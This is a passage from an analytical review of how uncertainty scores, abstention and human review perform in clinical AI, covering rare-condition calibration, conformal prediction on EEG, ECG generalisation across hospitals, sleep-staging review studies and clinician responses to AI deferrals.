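If withholding helps, the selective AUROC should be higher than the ordinary one. For all three networks it was lower:

| Network | AUROC | Selective AUROC | ECE, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements over time | 0.681 | 0.625 | 1.4 |
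| Chest X-ray | 0.654 | 0.643 | 9.4 |
| MedFuse (both) | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.1 |
| MedFuse with temperature scaling | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.0 |
| MedFuse with extra weight on rare conditions | 0.742 | 0.764 | 4.9 |

The averages don't show how much the effect differed between common and rare conditions. Withholding raised MedFuse's AUROC for all eight of the conditions that affected more than a quarter of patients, but lowered it for 15 of the other 17. The largest fall was for acute cerebrovascular disease (strokes and related conditions), which 8% of patients had. The ordinary AUROC was 0.856 and the selective AUROC was 0.560, not much better than chance.

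Temperature scaling could not have helped, because it keeps yes-or-no predictions in the same order.

The researchers changed the training penalty to give more weight to mistakes on patients who had a rare condition. This raised MedFuse's selective AUROC for all 17 of the less common conditions but lowered it for all eight common ones. For acute cerebrovascular disease, it rose from 0.560 to 0.872. With DrFuse and MeTra, two other networks that combine the same kinds of data, the extra weight only brought selective AUROC back up to the ordinary AUROC. Lechuga López and colleagues describe the gains as small, inconsistent and rarely significant, which seems too pessimistic for the rare conditions taken alone.

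### Confident answers about rare conditions

Their explanation is that the networks are overconfident about rare conditions and that averages hide it. Suppose 60 of 1,000 patients have a condition, and a network has learned nothing about it except how common it is. It gives everyone a probability of 6%, so its answer is always "no", with 94% confidence. That answer is right for 940 of the 1,000 patients, and the expected calibration error is zero. But for the 60 patients who have the condition, the answer is wrong every time:

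| | Patients | Confidence in "no" | Accuracy | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 60 | 94% | 0% | 94 |
| Do not have it | 940 | 94% | 100% | 6 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 94% | 94% | 0 |

MedFuse's results were similar for a group of upper respiratory diseases, which about 6% of patients had. The calibration error was 92 points for patients with one of the diseases, 5.5 for patients without, and 0.7 overall. Across all 25 conditions, the error averaged 49 points for patients with the condition, 9 for patients without it, and 2 overall.

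"Overconfidence" is a questionable name for this, because the network in the example is perfectly calibrated. Of all the patients to whom it assigns a 6% risk, 6% have the condition. For the 60 patients who have it, 6% looks too low in hindsight, as would any calibrated estimate made without further information. The problem is that the network cannot tell these 60 patients from the other 940.

Those patients are in danger, but an uncertainty score cannot flag the 60 missed cases if the network cannot distinguish them from the others.

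Lechuga López and colleagues also found that conditions with a larger calibration error among affected patients tended to have a lower selective AUROC. That is weak evidence that poor calibration caused the fall, because rarity alone can produce both. Consider a network that does know something about a condition that 80 of 1,000 patients have:

| Patients | Of whom have the condition | Calibrated probability | Probability after extra weight |
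|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 20 | 2.5% | 23% |
| 100 | 12 | 12% | 61% |
| 100 | 48 | 48% | 91% |

With the calibrated probabilities, the AUROC for all 1,000 patients is 0.82. The predictions for the 100 patients at 48% are the most uncertain, because 48% is closest to an even chance. These patients are also at the highest risk, and the network had been best at identifying them. If the software gives no answer for them, the AUROC for the remaining 900 falls to 0.64, even though every probability is correct.

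The last column shows what happens if each patient with the condition counts 11.5 times as much in training, which gives the 80 patients the same total weight as the other 920. The order of the patients by risk stays the same, but the most uncertain are now the 100 in the middle row. Withholding the answer for them leaves the AUROC at 0.82. This matches the real results, where extra weight helped with all the less common conditions. However, the extra weight also means that a patient with a 12% risk now has a displayed probability of 61%, so a clinician could not read that number as a risk and a hospital could not use it in a cost rule.

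So a fall in selective AUROC does not show that human review would fail. With the calibrated probabilities, the network predicts "no" for everyone and misses all 80 patients, but it withholds its predictions for 100 people, including 48 of those 80. A doctor who checked those 100 could find 60% of the missed cases, and the error rate among the other 900 would be 3.6%, compared with 8% among all 1,000. Selective AUROC doesn't measure this benefit because it counts only the patients who remain. That makes it misleading when a doctor reviews all the withheld cases, though it is fair when nobody does.

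### Prediction sets and new patients

Prediction sets can also meet their coverage target on average but miss it for particular groups. In *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, an older language model, to predict whether patients with acute kidney failure would die in hospital, given only the clinical notes from their first 24 hours in intensive care. The researchers used conformal prediction with a target coverage of 90%, and the sets contained the true outcome for 90.4% of patients. But coverage was 99.7% for patients who died and 81.1% for patients who survived.

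GPT-4o predicted death for almost all patients, so it was right about 93% of those who died but only 13% of those who survived. The researchers had also balanced the test so that half the patients died, compared with 19.3% of the original 4,714 admissions. At that original death rate, if coverage stayed at 99.7% for patients who died and 81.1% for survivors, overall coverage would be 85%, below the target.

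Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings*, tested whether a different way of setting the cut-off could protect against differences between patients. They used two collections of EEG recordings. In TUEV, the network assigns each piece of signal to one of six classes, including spikes, periodic discharges, eye movements and background activity. In TUAB, it labels the recording normal or abnormal.

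The standard method uses one cut-off for every new case, while the neighbour-based method sets a new one for each. It finds the held-out pieces of EEG whose internal features in the network are most similar to those of the new piece, and gives the closest ones the most weight. If the network performed badly on similar pieces, the cut-off becomes more lenient and the prediction set gets larger.

The researchers divided the data in two ways. One pooled all the pieces and split them at random, so that the same patient could appear in training, among the held-out cases and in the test. The other kept the test patients separate. With the random split and a target of 80%, the results on TUEV were:

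| | Standard sets | Neighbour-based sets |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 53% | 87% |
| Average number of labels per set | 0.90 | 1.22 |

The large gain of 34 percentage points for only a third of a label is hard to interpret because the standard method's result is suspicious. The conformal guarantee should hold after a random split, so standard sets should reach about 80%. They fell 27 points short, which suggests a fault in the experiment or an unreported difference between the two groups of pieces. The neighbour-based method may also have benefited from finding other pieces of the same patient's EEG, which a hospital would not have for a newly arrived patient.

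For new patients, every method fell short of its target, by a wide margin on TUEV and a smaller one on TUAB. The neighbour-based sets were also smaller than the others, which Chatterjee and colleagues take as a sign that the method had made them too small. Even the closest match for a new patient's EEG comes from someone else, whose signal may have been easy for the network to classify.

A third method gave more weight to held-out pieces that were typical of the new data, but it did no better than the standard method. It has to estimate how common each kind of signal is in the held-out data and in the new data, and these estimates are unreliable when the network represents each signal as a long list of numbers.

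### Electrocardiograms from other hospitals

Results for heart recordings are closer to those for sleep. *Uncertainty estimation for deep learning-based automated analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms* (Vranken, 2021) reports a simulation in which accuracy rose as the software referred more of its uncertain predictions to a physician. Cardiologists also agreed less often about recordings for which the network's predictions were uncertain.

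Barandas, Famiglini and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods in multi-label classification*, tested whether this holds at other hospitals. They trained networks on Chinese ECGs to recognise nine findings, such as atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers), and one recording could have several findings at once. They then compared five sources of uncertainty scores:

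- a single network
- Monte Carlo dropout
- a Laplace approximation, which estimates how far a trained network's internal settings could vary and still fit the data
- a deep ensemble of 15 networks
- an ensemble of 15 networks that each learned from a different random sample of the data

The deep ensemble did best overall. The researchers chose a cut-off that would withhold the answer for 15% of the training recordings, then applied it to new ones. They scored the labels with F1, which combines the share of reported findings that are correct with the share of true findings that the network reports, and has a maximum of 1. The last row of this table follows from the other figures in the paper:

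| Deep ensemble | China (same source) | Atlanta | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, all recordings | 0.856 | 0.736 | 0.699 |
| Recordings withheld | 21% | 39% | 32% |
| F1, remaining recordings | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.795 |
| Share of errors caught | 58% | 66% | 55% |
| Remaining recordings with an error | about 11% | about 19% | about 25% |

On the Chinese recordings, withholding a fifth caught 58% of the errors, slightly better than the usual result for sleep staging. The share withheld rose by half or more on the unfamiliar recordings, but this was not enough, because about one in four of the German recordings that the software did answer still contained an error.

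The ensemble's calibration worsened less than the single network's outside China. The single network's ECE rose from 0.047 on the Chinese recordings to 0.121 in Atlanta and 0.115 in Germany, while the ensemble's rose from 0.026 to 0.034 and 0.045. The highest predicted probability ranked errors best on the Chinese recordings, but scores based on disagreement between networks generally did better on the others. This would be expected if disagreement reflects model uncertainty, which should matter more at a new hospital.

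The hardest test used recordings whose only diagnoses were ones the networks had not been trained to recognize. With the same cut-off, the software withheld its answer on 63% of 2,214 recordings with signs of a heart attack and on 67% of 1,553 with signs of an enlarged heart chamber. For the other third or so, a clinician would have received a confident reading that could not include the correct diagnosis.

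In the same study, Barandas and colleagues retrained the ensemble on up to 3,200 recordings from the other hospitals. Performance improved faster when they picked the recordings with the highest uncertainty scores than when they picked at random. A hospital that pays cardiologists to label some of its own ECGs could use the scores to choose which ones.

### Recordings that clinicians decline to label

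Intensive-care monitors produce much noisier signals than a planned ECG. In *Quantifying deep neural network uncertainty for atrial fibrillation detection with limited labels* (2022), Chen, Javadi and colleagues asked critical-care physicians to name the rhythm in one 10-second segment from each of 984 patients at a hospital in Kingston, Ontario. The physicians abstained on 87 segments (9%), 85 of them because of noise.

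Because the hospital had no labelled recordings for training, the researchers trained a first network on a public collection of ordinary ECGs, used it to label 84,614 segments from the hospital, and trained a second network on those labels. During training, the software repeatedly removed labels that looked wrong. To measure uncertainty, the researchers combined Monte Carlo dropout with test-time augmentation, which blanks out a random tenth of the signal on each run and records how much the output changes.

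Learning from the hospital's own signals improved calibration, even though no person had checked the labels. The ECE was 0.14 to 0.16 for the first network and 0.06 to 0.08 for the second. With both uncertainty techniques, the second network found 77% of the segments with atrial fibrillation, but 41% of its alerts were false. These figures exclude segments on which the physicians abstained.

The network tended to be more uncertain about noisy segments and about those on which the physicians had abstained. Both differences were statistically significant, but this does not show how many of the 87 segments a particular cut-off would flag. The confidence scores were also less accurate on noisy signals, where the ECE was 0.16 to 0.19. Chen and colleagues could not check whether the network worked equally well for men and women or for different ages.

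### Why the results differ

A rare condition may provide too few cases for a network to learn what it looks like, or for researchers to check the network's confidence afterwards. In *Reply*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) explain that they did not report calibration for a network that screens ECGs for a weakly pumping heart because only 32 people in their study (0.054%) had the condition. With so few cases, the estimates would have been too imprecise to be useful.

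A second difference is the number of hospitals. Most of the sleep results came from the hospital that had supplied the training data, while the weakest EEG and ECG results came from new patients or new hospitals. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, a review, also describes substantial drops in performance between institutions, by amounts that vary. Some of the loss comes from equipment and can be corrected. In *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation*, filtering out interference and slow drift raised the AUROC on one dataset from 0.741 to 0.992. Where filtering works this well, it is better than sending thousands of doubtful recordings to a cardiologist.

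Hospitals also use labels differently. Barandas and colleagues found that the three ECG databases used different definitions of normal rhythm. When they restricted the normal German recordings to those that matched the Chinese usage, the ensemble's F1 on the German data rose from 0.559 to 0.699. Many of the apparent errors therefore came from differences in definition, and no uncertainty score based on the signal could have predicted them.

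When a condition is rare and experts disagree about its diagnosis, the choice of experts can determine the result of a test. Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, asked five to seven experts to read each of 604 EEGs for status epilepticus, a prolonged or repeated seizure that needs urgent treatment. A majority of the experts reading each EEG identified the condition in eight recordings. One expert recognised only one of the eight, and another recognised all of them but also reported the condition in about 14% of the other recordings. Some of the researchers work for Ceribell, which makes the EEG headband and the detection software.

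The software detected seven of the eight and raised about 36 false alarms. The study tested only its yes-or-no alerts, but a good uncertainty score could help a doctor decide which of the roughly 43 alerts to believe. Such a score would be difficult to test on these recordings because the number of true cases ranged from 4 to 18 when the researchers took the majority decision of every possible group of three experts.

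## What happened when a person reviewed the flagged epochs

The simulated reviewer in the Bern study always chose the label on file. A real technologist gets some flagged epochs wrong, including some that the model had right. Review therefore reduces errors only if the technologist labels more of the flagged epochs correctly than the model does.

### The break-even point

Take a night of 960 epochs, of which the model mislabels 144. The software flags the most uncertain fifth, 192 epochs, and 86 of those have wrong labels. The other 58 errors are in epochs that nobody will check. On the flagged epochs the model is right 106 times out of 192, or 55% of the time. If a technologist relabels all 192:

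errors after review = 58 + 192 × (1 − technologist's accuracy on flagged epochs)

| Technologist's accuracy on flagged epochs | Errors left in the night |
|---|---|
| 100% | 58 |
| 80% | 96 |
| 66% | 123 |
| 55% | 144 (no change) |
| 50% | 154 |

Two human scorers chose the same stage 66% of the time on the difficult nights that Strøm and colleagues had rescored. At that rate of agreement, the technologist checks about nine epochs for every error removed.

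The break-even point depends on which epochs the software flags. If it flagged epochs at random, the model would be right on 85% of them, and a technologist who was right 80% of the time would add about ten errors to the night. A good uncertainty score lowers the break-even point by flagging epochs that the model often gets wrong, but people tend to do badly on those epochs too.

Suppose scorers split 60:40 between N1 and N2 on a certain kind of epoch, and the reference is one scorer's label. A model that always answers N1 matches the reference 60% of the time. A technologist who scores like everyone else labels 60% of these epochs N1 and 40% N2, and so matches the reference 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Sending these epochs for review therefore lowers the measured agreement, even though the technologist is as good as the scorer who supplied the reference.

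### Twenty nights with a real reviewer

The rule of flagging every epoch with an entropy above 1 bit comes from *Statistical uncertainty quantification to augment clinical decision support* (Kang, DeYoung and colleagues, 2021), which also had a person review the flagged epochs. Kang and colleagues trained a statistical model on a single brain-wave channel from 20 people and tested it on 20 others, ten healthy and ten with sleep apnoea. One technologist then reviewed every flagged epoch using all the channels of the full recording, and could look at the epochs before and after. The software showed the model's labels for the other epochs but left the flagged ones blank, and the technologist had not seen the reference scoring.

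The abstract reports an average improvement in κ of 0.28. That figure does not describe the technologist's review. It matches a calculation in which the researchers replaced every flagged label with the reference label, as a perfect reviewer would have done. Averaging the results that the paper lists for each night gives:

| | 10 healthy people | 10 people with apnoea | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
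| Share of the night flagged | 25% | 55% | 40% |
| κ, model alone | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| κ after the technologist's review | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| κ after restricted review | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| κ with reference labels substituted | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Average review time | 22 minutes | 33 minutes | 27 minutes |

The actual review achieved nothing on average. Agreement rose on 11 nights, fell on seven and stayed the same on two.

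Much of the loss in agreement came from one night. The patient had 60 breathing events an hour, the software flagged 81% of the epochs, and the technologist spent 40 minutes reviewing them, the longest review of the 20. Agreement with the reference (κ) fell from 0.55 to 0.15. It would have risen to 0.95 if the flagged epochs had been given their reference labels, so almost all of the remaining disagreement was between the technologist and the reference scorer. Ordinary differences of opinion are an unlikely explanation, because the lowest κ for any pair of scorers in the Sleep Revolution project was 0.58. Without that night, average κ rises from 0.55 to 0.56, still a very small gain for nearly half an hour's work.

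The model labelled 67% of all epochs correctly. A rough conversion of the κ values to accuracy suggests that replacing the flagged labels with reference labels would have raised this to about 87%. The replacement would therefore have corrected about 20% of all epochs, and 40% were flagged, so about half of the flagged labels were wrong. Since the real review left average κ almost unchanged, even with the extra channels the technologist must also have matched the reference on only about half of the flagged epochs, which is roughly the break-even point.

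Entropy should be higher for wrong labels than for correct ones, and across all stages it was, averaging 1.07 bits for wrong labels and 0.63 for correct ones. Among N1 epochs, however, it was higher for correct labels, averaging 1.32 bits compared with 1.11 for wrong ones. Most of the correct N1 labels must have been above the 1-bit limit, so the technologist spent time reviewing epochs where any change would count as an error.

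### A restriction that needs the answer

The restricted review raised κ by 0.09. Kang and colleagues limited it to flagged epochs where the doubt was clinically relevant. They included confusion between REM and N3, for example, but left out confusion between Wake and N1, on which experts often disagree. However, they describe the restriction in terms of the true stage, which comes from the reference scoring, and a clinic that already had that scoring would not need the review. Rusanen and colleagues add that the improvement was statistically significant only for REM against N3, not for all five stages.

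A clinic could try a similar restriction based on the model's own probabilities, with reviewers skipping any epoch whose two most probable stages are Wake and N1. That might remove many pointless checks, but it would also leave uncorrected some errors that affect total sleep time. The 2021 results can't show whether the benefit would outweigh the harm.

Kang and colleagues also suggest replacing the reviewer with software that switches each uncertain epoch to its second most likely stage. If the probabilities are calibrated, this can only make the staging worse, because the second choice is less likely to be right than the first.

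The reported time saving also needs correcting. The abstract gives a 60% reduction compared with full manual review, but that is the share of epochs the software did not flag. For a 27-minute review to save 60% of the time, staging a whole night would have to take about 68 minutes. The twelve scorers mentioned earlier needed a median of 33 minutes for the stages alone. Compared with that median, the saving was closer to a fifth, and there was none for the people with apnoea. The comparison is loose because the scorers and the software were different. Still, the test nights averaged 871 epochs, so the technologist spent nearly five seconds on each flagged epoch, against about two seconds per decision in ordinary staging. Counting flagged epochs alone therefore probably underestimates the workload.

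This evidence comes from one technologist, 20 nights and a model much less accurate than current ones. A more accurate model would not by itself make review worthwhile. In the Bern recordings, about half of the flagged labels were wrong when the goal was 90% accuracy, so the break-even point for a reviewer there would be much the same.

### When experts checked every epoch

Choo and colleagues tested a commercial system, Neurobit PSG, on 86 patients at their Singapore hospital. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes it. The test used no flags, and technologists at the hospital reviewed all of the system's labels and corrected any they disagreed with, including breathing events and arousals. At least six months separated this review from the hospital's manual scoring of the same nights, so the reviewers were unlikely to remember the recordings. A technologist at an outside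 scoring company in the United States had also scored every night.

When a reviewer can see the model's label and leave it alone, only the changes matter. Review helps if more changes correct an error than spoil a correct label. The technologists changed 11.6% of the epochs, about 118 a night. The effect depended on whose scoring served as the reference:

| Reference | Agreement before review | Agreement after review | Net change per night |
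|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's own scoring | 79.6% | 82.2% | 27 more matches |
| The outside technologist | 79.6% | 78.4% | 12 fewer matches |
| Epochs on which both agreed | 89.4% | 89.8% | about 3 more matches |

The last row is the fairest test of whether the review corrected mistakes, because it leaves out epochs on which the two human scorings differed. In that row, the 118 changes produced a gain of about three epochs. Most of the other changes replaced the software's scoring with the hospital's, which Choo and colleagues describe as introducing a bias. Nearly half of all changes were between stages that human scorers often confuse: N2 to N1, Wake to N1, and N2 to N3.

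A hospital may have good reasons to want sleep scored in its own style. Bechny and colleagues present matching that style as a benefit, since the physician who signs the report is responsible for it and should see a hypnogram that fits their own reading of the rules. But a rise in agreement after review then measures conformity with that physician, and is weak evidence that the patient's sleep has been described more accurately.

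Review did help with measures that depend on a few epochs. One wrongly labelled epoch near the start of the night can shift the measured time to fall asleep by many minutes. Choo and colleagues used the intraclass correlation, for which 1 is perfect, to measure agreement with the average of the two human scorings. After review, it rose from 0.91 to 0.97 for the time to fall asleep, from 0.86 to 0.96 for the time to reach REM sleep, and from 0.46 to 0.89 for the number of arousals. Part of this rise may again reflect the hospital's scoring style, since its own scoring makes up half of the average.

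Scoring time fell from 71 minutes to 32, even though the technologists checked everything, because they had a draft to correct. Flags did not contribute to the saving. Choo and colleagues recommend scanning the staging quickly, with a focus on the first sleep and the first REM sleep after wakefulness, and reviewing arousals and types of apnoea thoroughly. They expect this to take about 15 minutes but did not test it.

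Their advice accounts for the consequences of an error, which an uncertainty score does not measure. A moderately uncertain epoch at the start of sleep may be more worth checking than a very uncertain one in the middle of a long stretch of N2.

### Reviewing only the "gray areas"

The closest thing to a test of flags with a reasonably modern network is the small study by Holm and colleagues, whose software leaves gaps in the hypnogram where the network is unsure. Three technologists each scored ten home recordings. For five of the nights they reviewed only the gaps. For the other five they followed their normal practice, which was to check every epoch of the labels from a standard commercial program. They marked arousals as well as sleep stages. The researchers compared the results with earlier scoring of the same nights by ten technologists:

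| | Experienced technologist 1 | Experienced technologist 2 | Less experienced technologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per night, full review | 30 | 37 | 111 |
| Minutes per night, gaps only | 21 | 26 | 46 |
| κ for the whole night, full review | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| κ for the whole night, gaps only | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| κ within the uncertain epochs, full review | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| κ within the uncertain epochs, gaps only | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

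All three technologists worked faster. The two experienced ones saved about ten minutes a night, and the less experienced one saved 65 minutes, which the abstract reports as the largest saving. Agreement held up much better than in Kang and colleagues' study. It rose substantially for one technologist, fell slightly for another and hardly changed for the third.

The less experienced technologist's results show a risk of checking only the flagged epochs. Agreement rose by 0.17 within those epochs but fell by 0.04 over the whole night, so the loss must have come from the other epochs, where the technologist did not check the network's labels. Holm and colleagues offer another explanation, that this technologist happened to get harder nights for the flagged-only review.

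The design can't show which is right. Each person scored different nights under the two conditions, with only five nights in each. The conditions also used different staging programs, so a change in agreement could come from the network's labels, the flags or the choice of nights. The time savings are more convincing than the changes in agreement, because scoring took less time in every comparison and reviewing fewer epochs should take less time.

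### How software shows its doubts

Designers have tried several ways of drawing a technologist's attention to uncertain epochs:

- Kang and colleagues' software removed the label from each uncertain epoch and left the rest.
- Holm and colleagues' software adds the word "uncertain" to the stage name as well as leaving a gap, so that a technologist can search for any gaps missed by eye.
- Bechny and colleagues colour the background of the hypnogram on a scale from green to red.
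- Rusanen and colleagues draw the probabilities of the five stages as stacked coloured bars, with grey shading over the epochs that exceed the cut-off.
- Somnolyzer, a commercial program, uses traffic-light colours, according to *Validation of the Somnolyzer 24×7 automatic scoring system in children*. Its confidence score comes from the output probabilities of a neural network.

A gap shows the reviewer where to look but not what the doubt is about. A colour scale also shows how strong the doubt is. Only the stacked bars show which stages the doubt is between. A technologist who needs only total sleep time has to know this to skip epochs where the doubt is between N2 and N3. Kang and colleagues, like Van der Plas and colleagues, suggest showing the two most likely stages so that the clinician can decide whether the difference is worth checking.

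Bechny and colleagues say that developers seldom consider what physicians need, but their study used a simulated physician. Holm and colleagues interviewed their three technologists. All three found the gaps easy to fit into their normal work and thought a more accurate staging model mattered. One said, "What I saw is that the algorithm is not good enough." Another thought its accuracy might already match the agreement between human scorers. The less experienced technologist wanted to see a number with each gap, "the percentage of the prediction or something like that".

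Two of the three also worried that the suggested stage was influencing their choice. *World of ScoreCraft* supports that concern. In this experiment, 16 technologists staged the same hour of sleep several times, and in some sessions half of the epochs came with a suggested stage. A robot symbol labeled some suggestions as AI's and a scientist symbol labeled others as a person's, but one technologist had supplied all of them, and the researchers had deliberately altered a fifth. Correct suggestions raised the technologists' accuracy and wrong ones lowered it. The symbol made no significant difference.

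The overall benefit of suggestions therefore depends on how often they are right, and they are right least often on flagged epochs. Hiding the labels, as Kang and colleagues did, keeps wrong suggestions from the reviewer but also discards useful information from the model. When the model's output is split between N1 and N2, for example, the low probabilities it gives REM and N3 are usually justified. Showing both candidates without marking a favourite would keep that information and avoid steering the reviewer towards one answer, but none of these studies tested this approach against the alternatives.

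People can get AI assistance from the start of scoring or in a quality-control pass afterwards. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compared these two timings for people marking arousals, and also compared transparent assistance with an opaque version. The paper warns that the verdict on AI assistance depends heavily on the reference standard and the measures used, as it did for sleep stages in Singapore.

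### What professional guidance requires

Rusanen and colleagues (2024) interpret the clinical recommendations of the time to mean that a clinic cannot rely on automatic sleep analysis alone and must review its results thoroughly. They cite the American Academy of Sleep Medicine's 2020 position statement. On that reading, a technologist would have to check more than the flagged epochs, however good the uncertainty score was. Rusanen and colleagues also call for prospective tests of their own flags in clinics.

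The academy updated its statement in November 2025. In *Artificial intelligence in sleep medicine*, Oks, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025) write that AI may make care more efficient and effective, but that clinics must use it responsibly and with a full appreciation of its current limitations. In its formal position, the academy calls for attention to the difficulty of validating AI clinically, its continued accuracy after a clinic has adopted it, and the need for tools that are clinically relevant and easy to use. The academy does not specify what share of epochs a technologist should review or what level of uncertainty makes review necessary, so each sleep centre has to decide.

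Relying on flags alone for that decision would be risky, because some failures affect a whole recording. Choo and colleagues describe a case from outside their study in which someone exported a recording labelled in microvolts when its values were in volts. Their software did not detect the error, which they say a technologist would have caught easily. A quick look at the whole night can reveal this sort of fault even if every epoch has a high confidence score.

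## Controlled experiments on clinicians who see scores or abstentions

Two of the three technologists who tested Holm and colleagues' software worried that its suggestions were influencing their choices. Such influence becomes automation bias when people accept suggestions without checking them enough. Uncertainty scores and abstentions should reduce this bias, because a low confidence score gives the clinician a reason to look again and an abstention leaves no suggestion to accept. Whether they do depends on how clinicians react, which tests on stored recordings can't measure.

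### What wrong advice does to accuracy

To measure automation bias, researchers need to know how people judge the same cases without advice. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. Automation bias may explain part of that gap, but correct advice also improves accuracy, and the software may fail more often on children who are hard for anyone to diagnose.

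*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) asked dermatologists for an answer before and after they saw AI advice. Their accuracy rose by 3% when the advice was correct and fell by 7% when it was wrong. Over all 24 cases, it rose only from 63% to 65%.

Wrong suggestions also misled sleep technologists in *World of ScoreCraft*, lowering their accuracy by about 3 percentage points on a standard recording and 7 points on a simultaneous recording from electrodes that patients apply to their own foreheads. The forehead set-up has no chin electrode for muscle tone, so the technologists had less information, which may be why suggestions influenced them more. The plan was for a fifth of the suggestions to be wrong, but about 32% were wrong on the standard recording and 42% on the forehead recording, because the technologist who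 supplied them already differed from the majority on many epochs. People may well trust a more reliable source more, and so miss a larger share of its mistakes.

### When the software withholds a prediction

A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know." The obvious remedy is selective prediction, in which the software abstains when it is too uncertain. Researchers who estimate its benefits from stored data usually assume that when the software abstains, clinicians decide exactly as they would have without it.

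Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested this assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states. Most were senior hospital physicians, and about a quarter were physician assistants or nurse practitioners. Each read nine cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. The experiment went as follows:

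1. For every case, the clinician saw the history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They rated the likelihood of three possible causes (pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease) from 0 to 100, then chose treatments. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none.
2. The first three cases came without AI.
3. In the other six, a model gave its own 0-to-100 score for each cause. By random assignment, 125 clinicians saw every score. For the other 134, the message "the model defers to you" replaced some of them.

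No uncertainty score decided which predictions to hide. The researchers picked them by hand, choosing 28 of the model's 135 predictions on which its average accuracy was only 10%. The other 107, which everyone in the AI cases could see, were 91% accurate. The results below concern only the 28, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
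| Correct diagnoses | 66% (56–75) | 56% (46–66) | 64% (54–73) |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% (54–73) | 53% (42–63) | 58% (47–67) |
| Condition present but missed | 39% (30–48) | 44% (35–54) | 46% (37–56) |
| Condition absent but diagnosed | 27% (14–45) | 43% (25–62) | 21% (10–37) |
| Treatment given but not needed | 38% (22–57) | 53% (34–71) | 40% (23–59) |

Bad predictions lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by ten points, and hiding the predictions restored eight of those points. The ten-point drop was statistically significant, but the two-point gap between no AI and hidden predictions was not. The intervals overlap substantially, but this doesn't rule out a real difference, because each interval includes uncertainty about how hard the 28 diagnoses were, which affects all three columns alike.

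However, both tests used the no-AI cases as the baseline, which every clinician did first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. Only the comparison between shown and hidden predictions was randomized, and the paper gives no significance test for it.

The abstract reports that clinicians missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments, in relative terms, when the model deferred than when there was no AI. The rise in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was.

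Diagnostic accuracy fell more among physician assistants and nurse practitioners than among physicians. Their accuracy fell from 72% without AI to 51% with bad predictions and 66% with hidden ones, while physicians' accuracy fell from 65% to 59% and 63%. The study was too small to test these differences.

A real uncertainty score would also hide some correct predictions, which help clinicians. On the 107 mostly correct predictions, accuracy was 80% without AI and 85% with it. If a share w of the doubtful predictions are wrong, showing them changes accuracy by about −10w + 5(1 − w) points, and hiding them changes it by −2 points. As a rough estimate, hiding is therefore better only if w is more than 7/15, or 47%. In the Bern sleep recordings, about half of the flagged labels were wrong, so by this estimate hiding them would have made almost no difference. The intervals are wide enough that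 the true break-even point could be well above or below 47%.

### Why silence might be read as "nothing there"

Clinicians who saw the deferral message missed more conditions but also made fewer false diagnoses. Signal detection theory offers a way to check whether their judgement got worse or whether they had simply become more reluctant to diagnose. It measures how well people tell the sick from the well:

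d′ = z(share of true cases found) − z(share of false alarms)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Without AI, d′ was 0.28 + 0.61 = 0.89. With hidden predictions it was 0.10 + 0.81 = 0.91, and with bad predictions shown it was only 0.15 + 0.18 = 0.33. On these averages, the deferral message hardly changed the clinicians' ability to discriminate but made them want more evidence before making a diagnosis.

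The treatment results fit this less well. Clinicians missed more treatments when the model deferred, but they gave about as many unneeded ones as they had without AI (40% against 38%). If the increase in missed treatments is real, deferral left more patients without treatment they needed and did not reduce unneeded treatment.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest three reasons. One is that clinicians took the deferral to mean the condition was absent. The researchers had tried to prevent this by asking what a deferral meant and letting participants continue only after they chose the right answer, that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". But participants could have chosen correctly and still forgotten the definition by the time they reviewed a patient's chart.

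Another possible reason is that the message appeared alongside scores for other diagnoses. If pneumonia has a score of 90 and heart failure has only a message, pneumonia comes to mind. An earlier experiment on wildlife photographs, which Jabbour and colleagues cite for contrast, avoided this problem because its software gave either a complete answer or none.

The remaining suggestion is that a deferral makes a case seem harder, so clinicians think more slowly and analytically, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. This looks like the weakest of the three explanations, because perceived difficulty rose only from 1.17 to 1.27 on a four-point scale, and analytic thinking doesn't explain why the extra errors were mostly omissions.

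Anyone who read the message as "probably absent" was mistaken. The paper's figures imply that the patient had the condition in roughly half of the 28 hidden predictions, compared with about a third of all 135. The same can happen with a well-calibrated model of a rare condition, because its most uncertain predictions can be for the patients at highest risk. An abstention of this kind should make a doctor more suspicious that the condition is present.

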